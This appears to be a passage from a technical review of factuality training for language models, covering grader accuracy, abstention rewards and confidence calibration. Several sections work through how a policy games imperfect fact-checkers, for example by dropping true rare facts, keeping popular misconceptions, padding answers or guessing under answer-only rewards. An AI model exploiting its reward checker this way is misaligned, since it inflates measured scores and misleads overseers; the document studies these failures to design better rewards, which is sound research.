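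The study doesn't show whether thinking makes a model more or less likely to abstain. Its prompts asked only for short answers, and fewer than 5% of responses were partial, unverifiable or missing. The grade excludes these responses, so a model that answered correctly once and declined seven times would get a perfect score. When thinking failed to retrieve a fact under these conditions, the model nearly always gave a wrong answer, and it is unclear whether it would have declined if the prompt had offered that option.

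## How reliable the automatic checkers are

Most of the figures so far come from automatic graders, and the training experiments use the same kinds of grader to compute rewards. A grading error that would only shift a score in a benchmark recurs throughout training, so the policy can learn to exploit it or to avoid whatever triggers it.

### Graders that work from memory

Trained preference scorers and judging models usually see only the question and the answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models of both types. Its factuality part has 475 questions from real chats, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. A model passes a question if it ranks the accurate answer first, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives some results in per cent, with the mathematics part for comparison.

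| Grader | Type | Factuality | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5-72B) | judging model | 87.2 | 72.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | trained scorer | 84.6 | 77.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | judging model | 82.7 | 74.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | judging model | 75.5 | 89.8 |
| URM (Llama-3.1-8B) | trained scorer | 68.8 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | judging model | 67.4 | 85.2 |

Among these models, which date from mid-2025 or earlier, an eight-billion-parameter scorer beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by nine points on factuality but lost to it by twelve on mathematics. Skill at reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee skill at spotting factual errors. A score of 84.6% means that in about 15% of the groups, the scorer gave its highest reward to an answer containing an error, although an accurate answer was available.

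The labels come from language models, so the scores do not measure agreement with people. Two models judged each answer, and labels were kept only if both agreed, with spot checks by the researchers. If both models missed an error, a grader that caught it loses points. The older *RM-Bench* (2024) used human annotators. It started from 519 chat questions, each paired with an accurate answer and a version with inserted errors, and kept only the 183 for which the annotators found both versions suitable.

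A judge can also detect an error but give it little weight in the score. When Chen, Asai and colleagues corrected the factual error in one response, their judge's score for it rose by 0.1 on a 0–10 scale.

Qiu and colleagues tested how well 14 models, half of them newer than those above, detect errors. They took passages from Wikipedia and question-answering datasets and had language models insert errors, such as a shifted date or a swapped name. In a manual check of 100 samples per subset, about 98% of the inserted errors in the text passages were valid. The tested models had to say from memory whether a passage contained an error, or answer "uncertain" for half a mark. The last column below gives accuracy excluding "uncertain" answers.

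| Model (English passages) | Score | "Uncertain" | Accuracy when it commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 16.6% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 0.9% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 8.5% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 15.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65.3% | 55.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 0.3% | 53.8% |

When GPT-5 Mini gave a verdict, it was right more often than GPT-5.4, despite its mediocre score. It may have given verdicts only on the easier passages. A reward could still count its firm verdicts and treat "uncertain" as neutral, but this would leave many answers unscored.

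Most of the models seem to flag too many unaltered passages as wrong. On average, the 14 models caught between 77% and 88% of the altered passages, depending on how subtle the change was, but their overall scores averaged about 65%. If half the test passages were unaltered, as the balanced sampling suggests, the models scored only about 48% on those. Identifying which words were wrong was harder still. On a measure that combines missed and misplaced errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73% and GPT-5.4 scored 43%.

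Qiu and colleagues compared five Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, and found that thinking made them somewhat better at detecting, locating and correcting inserted errors. In one passage, a model's trace included the facts that Samsung televisions run on Tizen and that webOS belongs to LG, which led it to catch a swap it had missed with thinking off. On descriptions of invented people and places, thinking made the models flag more and answer "uncertain" less. Every description in that set was fictional, so a checker that rejects everything would score perfectly on it, and the change may reflect a greater tendency to flag text rather than greater accuracy. Web search results generally helped more than thinking did, mostly for the weaker models.

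### Checkers that read evidence

An *entailment model* decides whether a document supports a claim. *SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) compares several such checkers on ClearFacts, a set of 1,590 claims with their sources, using macro F1, which averages performance on supported and unsupported claims. The specialised models ClearCheck-8B and MiniCheck-7B score about 84 and 81.2, figures taken from the team that built ClearFacts and ClearCheck. GPT-4o-mini scores 69.8, but the comparison is uneven because it also had to write out its evidence and reasoning. The comparison omits HHEM-2.1, a widely used entailment model from Vectara.

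A checker's gains from specialised training do not always carry over to new text. Yuan and colleagues retrained a seven-billion-parameter checker on examples aimed at its weak points, and its score rose 14.9 points on HaluEval but fell 12.4 on TruthfulQA. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on passages with inserted errors. The models improved on new passages of the same sort but got worse on English text from another benchmark. In reinforcement learning, the policy's answers change during training, so the checker will be used on text increasingly unlike the text it was trained on.

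An entailment test also gives the checker the right document, whereas a retrieval-based checker must first find one. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) audited VeriScore, a retrieval-based checker, on 300 claims from six models. Two of the researchers labelled the claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84% of the claims, while the two annotators matched each other on only 78%, so some of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task itself. Where both annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected.

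Those percentages describe the checker's verdicts, so calculating how often it rejects a supported claim also requires the share of claims it accepts. In the same study, the checker accepted about 35% of the untrained model's claims on biographies and 62% on general questions.

| Per 100 claims | Biographies | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, and supported | 34 | 60 |
| Accepted, but unsupported | 1 | 2 |
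| Rejected, but supported | 23 | 13 |
| Rejected, and unsupported | 42 | 25 |
| Supported claims that VeriScore rejects | 40% | 18% |
| Unsupported claims that VeriScore accepts | 2% | 7% |

This estimate is rough because it applies one pair of percentages to two quite different sets of questions. Even so, the imbalance is large, with VeriScore often rejecting supported claims and rarely accepting unsupported ones. It probably rejects true claims even more often than the estimate suggests, because the human labels also counted claims as unsupported when the evidence was inconclusive.

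The choice of evidence matters at least as much as the checker's judgment. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, measured precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the models changed. The articles supported two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. Claim extraction is also unstable, as two runs of VeriScore on the same responses extracted identical claims from fewer than half of them.

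### What a policy learns from the errors

A checker can accept a false claim (*false acceptance*), which rewards the model for making it, or reject a true one (*false rejection*), which penalises the model for making it.

Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, of which 16 are true, and the checker rejects 10% of true claims and accepts 20% of false ones. On average it accepts 14.4 true claims and 0.8 false ones. Measured precision is therefore 15.2/20, or 76%, while actual precision is 80%. The checker rejects 4.8 claims, and a third of these are true.

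With $p$ for actual precision, $a$ for the false rejection rate and $b$ for the false acceptance rate,

$$\text{measured precision} = b + (1 - a - b)\,p$$

which here is $0.2 + 0.7p$. If the errors fell at random, measured precision would still rise whenever actual precision did, only 70% as fast. The policy would learn more slowly, but it would learn to drop false claims.

In practice, however, a checker's errors cluster on certain kinds of claims. A checker could still reject 10% of true claims and accept 20% of false ones on average if 12 of the 16 true claims were well-known facts that it always accepted and the other four were rare facts that it accepted 60% of the time. Of the four false claims, three would be plain errors that it always rejected, and one would be a popular misconception, repeated on many websites, that it accepted 80% of the time.

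| The answer after each cut | Claims | Accepted on average | Measured precision | Actual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing dropped | 20 | 15.2 | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| Three plain errors dropped | 17 | 15.2 | 89.4% | 94.1% |
| Four rare facts dropped as well | 13 | 12.8 | 98.5% | 92.3% |
| Misconception dropped as well | 12 | 12.0 | 100% | 100% |

Dropping a claim raises measured precision whenever the checker accepts that claim less often than it accepts the answer's claims on average. The model drops the plain errors first, as the designers want. It drops the rare facts next, because dropping one raises the score to 91.3%, while dropping the misconception raises it only to 90.0%. During this stage, the measured score rises by nine points while actual precision falls.

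Training may never remove the misconception. If the reward is +1 for each accepted claim and −2 for each rejected one, the average reward is +0.4 for the misconception and −0.2 for a rare fact. The policy then maximises its reward by keeping the false claim and leaving out the four true ones.

A checker may wrongly reject a conclusion the model has inferred, just as it may wrongly reject a rare fact. "King John granted Magna Carta sixteen years after he came to the throne" follows from the dates 1199 and 1215, but perhaps no web page states this directly. The checker will then accept it only if the search returns both dates and the checker does the subtraction. Thinking traces contain many more such inferences than answers do.

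### "Supported" and "not contradicted"

One remedy for false rejection is to penalise only claims that the evidence contradicts. Claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts then go unpunished, whether they are true or false.

| Claim | Reward for "supported" | Reward for "not contradicted" |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the search finds it | passes | passes |
| True, but the search finds nothing | penalised | passes |
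| False, and a source contradicts it | penalised | penalised |
| False, but no source mentions it | penalised | passes |
| False, and the sources repeat it | passes | passes |
| True, but irrelevant to the question | passes | passes |

One of the invented passages that Qiu and colleagues wrote for their benchmark describes lunar ceremonies established in the "Kingdom of Virell" in 1873. No historian has written that the kingdom never existed, so a checker that looks only for contradictions finds none. Training with such a checker gives a policy no incentive to stop inventing details about obscure subjects, where contradicting evidence is scarcest. Rewarding support fixes this but also discourages true statements about the same subjects, as the fourth row shows.

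The two rules also behave differently when the search returns only irrelevant documents. A strict "not contradicted" rule passes every answer in the group, so the policy learns nothing from the question. Under a "supported" rule, a stray sentence may happen to back one answer's claims, and the update then reinforces that answer. Chen, Asai and colleagues cite resistance to retrieval noise as an advantage of scoring contradictions. They also discard training questions with fewer than three retrieved documents, which avoids some unreliable rewards but removes many of the obscure topics on which models most need correcting.

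Their reward judges the response as a whole, so a correct answer is more likely to be wrongly failed the longer it is. If the checker wrongly sees a contradiction in 1% of true claims, independently of one another, a fully correct answer of ten claims passes 90% of the time, but one of 30 claims passes only 74% of the time ($0.99^{30}$). This creates an incentive for shorter answers. The reward is also least effective at removing the last remaining error in an answer. If the checker misses half of all false claims, an answer with four false claims passes only 6% of the time, but an answer with one passes half the time.

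### Optimising against an imperfect reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the classic account of what happens when a policy pushes hard against an imperfect scorer, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They let one large reward model stand in for human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised policies against the small ones. The small model's score kept rising. The large model's score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. For reinforcement learning they fitted the large model's score with the curve

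$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 and 0.5, the true reward is 1 at $d = 1$, peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7 and is back to zero at $d = 7.4$. The rare facts in the example above produce the same pattern on a small scale.

Later work suggests that a reward model's benchmark accuracy poorly predicts how well it will train a policy. Malik and colleagues first used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 pre-generated answers. Benchmark scores predicted those results well (a correlation of 0.87), and the factuality score was the most predictive part. They then used PPO to train the same starting policy separately with each of 17 of the reward models. Among those that suited the policy, models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to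 similar results. Reward models built on a different model family from the policy's did much worse, including some with the highest benchmark scores.

That experiment shows that a grader has to be accurate on the answers written by the particular policy being trained. It does not show whether quality falls after a peak, because Malik and colleagues report only the best checkpoint from each run. They also cite Razin and colleagues (2025), who found that accuracy is not enough if the reward model gives a policy's answers nearly identical scores. In GRPO, such scores leave little advantage to learn from or, if the update divides by the standard deviation, cause tiny differences to be magnified.

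The clearest sign of a misdirected reward in factuality training is what happened when Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the general judge that added only 0.1 for a corrected error. The share of incorrect claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. Claim-by-claim rewards can also be exploited, for example by padding an answer with true but irrelevant facts.

Disappointing results do not always come from over-optimisation, though. Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with each of five published factuality methods and scored all the answers with all five rewards. Only two of the rewards gave the highest scores to the model trained on them, and one of those did so only because the other models' answers failed its format check. The reward from the FLAME method scored the untrained model's answers above those of the model trained on it. A model that has not raised its own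 reward is unlikely to have over-optimised it, and these runs used smaller training budgets than the originals.

### Combining preference with factual checks

A designer can combine a preference scorer, which may miss errors, with a fact-checker, which may miss irrelevance. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng and colleagues, 2025) does this. As Chen, Kulikov and colleagues describe it, the system compares pairs of answers using an ordinary preference model and verification agents such as FActScore. Its verdicts supply the data for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers.

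Whether a factual check leads to correct answers being rewarded depends partly on its weight. Suppose the preference scorer gives 0.9 to a polished paragraph that dates Magna Carta to 1225 and 0.6 to a plain one with the right year, while the factual check gives them 0.5 and 1. If the factual check has weight $w$, the totals are $0.9 + 0.5w$ and $0.6 + w$, so the correct paragraph scores higher only if $w$ exceeds 0.6. At $w = 0.5$, the incorrect paragraph scores higher even though the checker caught the error, so a better checker would not help.

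DPO usually trains on answers collected beforehand, so the policy has fewer chances to exploit the checker than in online reinforcement learning, where its new answers are scored throughout training. But as the policy changes, the preference pairs become less similar to the answers it currently produces.

The main reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues puts a similar combination into online training. With $F$ supported claims out of $T$, it is

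$$\frac{F}{T+1} + 0.1 \times [\text{the judge prefers the answer to the reference}]$$

where the bracket is 1 or 0. In an answer with 20 claims, turning one unsupported claim into a supported one adds 1/21, or 0.048. The judge's whole verdict on quality and relevance is therefore worth about two claims. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with this reward, they found that the factual term dominated and that the relevance term contributed little.

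### When a second checker confirms the gains

A policy trained against one checker may learn to score well on it without becoming more truthful, so careful researchers evaluate the policy with a different checker. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained with their own fast version of VeriScore, in which Llama-3.3-70B extracts and judges the claims, and evaluated with the original, which uses two smaller fine-tuned models. For overall quality, they trained with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge and evaluated with GPT-4o. They describe using separate VeriScore versions as "partial evidence" against overfitting to one checker.

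When two versions of a checker that use different models agree, that is good evidence that the policy has not just found wording that fools one particular model. Agreement is little help in detecting weaknesses that both versions share. Both search the web, reject true claims when the search finds nothing, accept misconceptions that websites repeat, and ignore relevance. In the 20-claim example, a second checker of the same kind would also report that precision rose from 89% to 98%, when it actually fell.

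The test by Chen, Asai and colleagues is somewhat more independent of the training reward. During training, Qwen3-32B looks for contradictions in the whole response, while in the evaluation GPT-4.1 models check whether each claim is supported. A policy that relied on invented but uncontradicted details would do badly in that evaluation, but one that merely avoided rare facts would still do well, because both checkers rely on retrieved text.

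Changing the source of evidence is a harder test, as the reshuffled ranking on Wikipedia showed, and using human labels is harder still. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, citing Min and colleagues, put the cost of human checking at about $4 per response. At that price, checking 200 of the model's answers from before training and 200 from after would cost $1,600.

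## Training experiments that reward abstention or stated confidence

The comparisons of released models did not show whether reinforcement learning teaches models to guess. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this by counting refusals before and after training in four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and rewarded only correct final answers. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

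To test for guessing, researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini edit competition problems so that the information given no longer determined an answer. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, which leaves an average of 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. The edited version omits "starting with 1". A model trained in the ordinary way assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37. That answer fits if the integers run from 27 to 44, but the original solution also fits, and the edited problem gives no reason to prefer either.

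On unanswerable word problems labelled by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to answer 30% of the time before training and 8% after. The other models also refused less often after training. But all four refused only 0 to 20% of the time on average before training, so they were already mostly guessing.

Song, Shi and Zhao then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for declining to answer them. The table gives percentages for training without and with the replacement.

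| Model | Declines unanswerable maths | Declines unanswerable factual questions | Grade-school maths | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 73 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 | 25 → 23 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 → 90 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 | 25 → 23 | 57 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 1 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 | 23 → 22 | 57 → 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 75 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 | 11 → 9 | 15 → 12 |

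The study includes no *answerable* factual questions, so a model that declined everything outside mathematics would score 100% in the factual column. The 99% in that column looks like the best result, since the training contained only mathematics, but it may reflect either good judgment or a blanket refusal.

Accuracy on hard mathematics fell slightly in most cases. The AMC losses look worst, but that test has only 40 problems, each run eight times, so eight points is about three problems. The smallest model lost ten points there but barely learned to decline, so declining cannot explain its loss. Chance, or having fewer ordinary problems to train on, seems more likely. Training on a larger share of unanswerable problems clearly harmed some models. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

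Bad labels may have caused some of the decline. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's edits and judged about 87% of them correct. If the other edited problems were still solvable, the reward taught the models to give up on solvable problems. Song, Shi and Zhao argue that the models learnt to reason about their own uncertainty, but their direct evidence is one example reasoning trace, and they don't report trace lengths in their main results.

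### Three values instead of two

Training on unanswerable problems requires someone to label them. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by applying the same reward rule to every question: +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Its comparison method gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, including an abstention.

The table shows the advantages GRPO computes under each reward in three invented groups of eight outputs, using the formula that divides by the standard deviation. Each cell gives the advantages of a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer.

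| Group: right, abstaining, wrong | Two-valued reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 6 | – / 0 / 0 | – / +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 1, 2, 5 | +2.65 / −0.38 / −0.38 | +2.12 / +0.71 / −0.71 |
| 4, 2, 2 | +1.00 / −1.00 / −1.00 | +0.90 / −0.30 / −1.51 |

With two reward values, the update never favours abstaining. With three, it favours abstaining whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. The second row is a counterexample to Wei and colleagues' claim that any group containing a right answer discourages abstention. The break-even point is a 50% chance of being right, below which abstaining gives the higher expected reward.

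Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The models answered with retrieved documents in one condition and from memory in the other. A larger Llama model compared each answer with the reference answer. The cells give the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, averaged over the four sets except in the last row.

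| Test | Before training | Two-valued reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Llama, memory | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Qwen, documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |
| Qwen, memory | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |
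| Llama, documents, MuSiQue only | 12.5 / 73.0 / 14.5 | 26.1 / 73.7 / 0.2 | 15.0 / 15.9 / 69.1 |

The second row is the clearest evidence so far that answer-only rewards lead models to guess. Llama stopped abstaining completely, and its share of right answers rose by 4.6 points while its share of wrong answers rose by 10.2. A benchmark that reported only accuracy would have shown an improvement.

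The three-valued reward removed most of the wrong answers but also many right ones. When Llama was given documents, it lost the most right answers on MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps. There it gave 11 fewer right answers and 58 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than with the two-valued reward, an exchange many users would accept. These figures do not show whether the lost right answers were lucky guesses or the product of sound reasoning.

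The only mathematics test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Llama's accuracy on it rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, and its abstentions rose from 0.7% to 2.7%, so the model had not learned a general habit of refusing, at least on easy problems. When Wei and colleagues instead used supervised fine-tuning to teach the same model to say "I don't know" to the CRAG questions it had failed in all 256 attempts, it declined 91.3% of the GSM8K problems.

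None of this tests hard mathematics, and the results do not include trace lengths, which the training setup capped at 2,048 tokens. A judging model's score for the quality of the reasoning rose from 50.2% to 56.6%, mostly because the trained model gave more right answers. Before training, the reasoning behind right answers scored 92%, behind wrong answers 12.1%, and behind abstentions 0%. Applying those rates to the trained model's mix of answers gives about 54.4%.

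Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. When that reward is $a$, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining if the chance of being right exceeds $(1+a)/2$. These are the results for Llama on CRAG with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
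| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to +0.5 reduced right answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6 points. About 63% of the answers given up were right, between the two break-even points, as theory predicts. When the reward rose from −0.5 to 0, only about 13% of the answers given up were right, somewhat below the predicted 25% to 50%. These figures compare separate training runs, so they can match the theory only roughly.

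### Why the model did not stop answering

With rewards like this, a model that starts out mostly wrong can learn to abstain on every question. Llama was fairly safe from this on CRAG with documents because it initially got 48.8% of questions right and 43.5% wrong. Qwen answering from memory was in more danger, with 30.6% right and 48.1% wrong, and it eventually abstained on 66% of CRAG questions.

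It probably stopped there because GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same question. Training on questions the model usually gets right therefore keeps reducing abstention, however many other questions it fails. The KL penalty is unlikely to have helped much, since its coefficient was 0.001.

However, the model did collapse in one run, when Wei and colleagues replaced the judging model with a simple rule-based checker. Wrong answers fell to 3.6% and the score (right minus wrong) was −3.6, so the model gave essentially no right answers and abstained on about 96% of questions.

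The likely cause is false rejection. One CRAG question is about how many times Lizzo has won a certain Grammy, and the reference answer is a sentence saying that she never has. A model that answers "0" is right, but a rule that compares strings would probably mark it wrong. If a checker accepts a share $s$ of right answers, a right answer receives an average reward of $2s - 1$. When $s$ is below one half, a right answer therefore receives less on average than "I don't know". The three-valued reward needs a checker that accepts right answers in different wordings. The reward's success with short answers may not carry over to long ones, where checkers reject many true claims.

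Two other large models graded the CRAG answers and judged 18.2% and 20.2% of them wrong, close to the original 19.4%, so the improvement does not depend on one judge. An explicit value for abstention may not be necessary, since the contradiction-based reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues also led a model to abstain without one.

### Paying for an honest number

A model can also answer every question and state how confident it is, leaving the reader to decide which answers to trust. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward, called RLCR, is

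$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared error is the *Brier score*, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to grade forecasts.

| | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 |
| Wrong answer | 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 | 0 − 0.09 = −0.09 |

Suppose the answer has a chance $p$ of being right. The expected reward is

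$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last form creates both incentives. For any answer, the policy maximises its expected reward by stating $q = p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, so the policy should choose the answer most likely to be right.

The first term of the reward is necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn −0.25 at best, while a deliberately absurd answer with zero confidence would earn 0. A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest confidence, but even with the first term, the even-chance answer would earn $0.5 + \ln 0.5 = -0.19$, still less than the absurd answer. Damani and colleagues show that the squared penalty avoids this problem because it is bounded.

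The reward also gives the model less incentive to improve on hard problems. If longer reasoning raises the chance of success from 5% to 15%, the best expected reward rises by only 0.02, compared with 0.17 for a rise from 80% to 90%. An answer-only reward rises by 0.10 in both cases. GRPO offsets much of this difference by dividing each question's rewards by their standard deviation, but a version without that division would put less weight on problems the model rarely solves.

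Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL anchor. One experiment used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of these questions, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs. The other experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so 0 is perfect.

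| Training | Accuracy in domain | Calibration error in domain | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (HotpotQA) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, answer only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (mathematics) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, answer only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
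| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a point in the training domain and had mixed effects on accuracy elsewhere. Its calibration was far better than under answer-only training, though its calibration error of 0.21 or 0.25 on unfamiliar questions is still large. In mathematics, RLCR's in-domain calibration error was matched by a separate seven-billion-parameter classifier that estimated whether the answer-only model was right. Outside the training domain, RLCR did slightly better than the best such classifier and needed no second model.

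A model can have a low calibration error even if its stated confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 62% of the time and always states 0.62 has no calibration error, but it gives every answer the same confidence. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On HotpotQA, RLCR raised AUROC from 0.50 under answer-only training to 0.69, a useful but modest improvement.

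This is one of the few studies here that report output length. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model wrote 249 tokens on average and the answer-only model wrote 92. Most of the increase was the uncertainty analysis, which comes after the answer. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip it, the length fell to 113 tokens and accuracy barely changed, from 62.1% to 61.7%, but calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The longer output is therefore not evidence of deeper problem-solving. The traces are also very short by the standards of reasoning models, and the published length comparison covers only the models trained on HotpotQA.

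### Confidence stuck near the top

RLCR can only reinforce confidence values that the policy produces during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per problem from three newer models and found that fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong. When they trained one of them, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR, calibration error fell but AUROC did not improve. The model mostly shifted between a few high confidence values.

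Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem but states 0.9 in 98% of its outputs and 0.2 in the rest. The accurate value, 0.2, appears in only about 15% of groups of eight outputs. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the push towards a value is proportional to how often the model already produces it. The push towards 0.2 is therefore about 0.01, compared with 0.12 if the model used both values equally often. GRPO's division by the standard deviation strengthens the update when the rare value does appear, but evidently not enough to prevent the bunching that Wang and colleagues observed.

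The trained model's confidence hardly changed with difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics sets, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their fix, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model produces 50 responses to each problem, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the problem's success rate and the response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 10 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.1, so the average target equals the success rate of 0.2. The training data contain equal numbers of responses for each target value, so the model practises the whole range. It learns to state confidence from all the responses but learns reasoning only from the right ones.

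With this preparation, RLCR's calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects. Mathematical accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.2%. The mathematics tests included olympiad problems and three years of the AIME, a difficult American school competition, so this is better evidence about hard reasoning than most of the studies above. Wang and colleagues also tested several token limits on the 2026 AIME. Accuracy stayed comparable at each limit, and at 10,000 tokens calibration error fell from 0.23 to 0.11. These tests show that the repair works at different lengths, but the main results do not include the actual lengths of the models' traces.

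### Does stating confidence cost accuracy?

Damani and colleagues found that RLCR caused almost no loss of mathematical accuracy. Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the comparison in *RL-ARC* with three models and a test set that included competition problems, and found larger losses.

| Comparison in mathematics | Accuracy, answer only → RLCR | Calibration error, answer only → RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 |
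| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B distilled from R1 | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 64.2% → 65.3% | 0.32 → 0.14 |

Calibration improved every time, while the effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of one point to a loss of seven. The seven-point loss is too large to dismiss, and it occurred in a model that had already learnt to reason at length by imitating R1. This is the kind of model whose reasoning depth a designer would most want to preserve, but one model is not enough to tell whether its earlier training caused the loss.

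A possible cause is that RLCR gives the solution and the confidence a single reward. A right answer never scores below 0 and a wrong one never scores above it, but GRPO compares outputs within a group, so a right answer can get a negative advantage and a wrong one a positive advantage. If four outputs are all right and one states a confidence of 0.3 while the others state 0.9, that one has an advantage of −1.73. The update then makes every token of a correct solution less likely because the confidence stated at the end was too low. If all four are wrong and state the same confidences as before, the one that states 0.3 gets +1.73, and its faulty reasoning becomes more likely. Training that rewards only the answer would give every output in both groups an advantage of zero.

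DCPO, a method from Ma and colleagues (2026), avoids this by scoring the two parts separately. It rewards the solution for correctness and the confidence for closeness to a mixture of the answer's correctness and the group's accuracy (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*). Separate scoring should in theory protect the reasoning, but in tests by Wang and colleagues, DCPO reached 64.7% in mathematics and plain RLCR reached 65.3%, so RLCR's shared reward did no visible harm to that model.

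### A second confidence, for the reasoning

Lee and Lee's own remedy, RL-ARC, has the model state two figures: a confidence $c_a$ in its answer and a confidence $c_r$ in its reasoning. No outside scorer reads the trace, so both are the model's own estimates. The reward is RLCR's minus

$$\lambda_{\text{pos}}(c_a - c_r)^2 \ \text{ if right}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,c_r^2 \ \text{ if wrong}$$

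where the two $\lambda$s are adjustable weights. A right answer therefore loses reward if the two figures disagree, and a wrong answer loses reward for confident reasoning.

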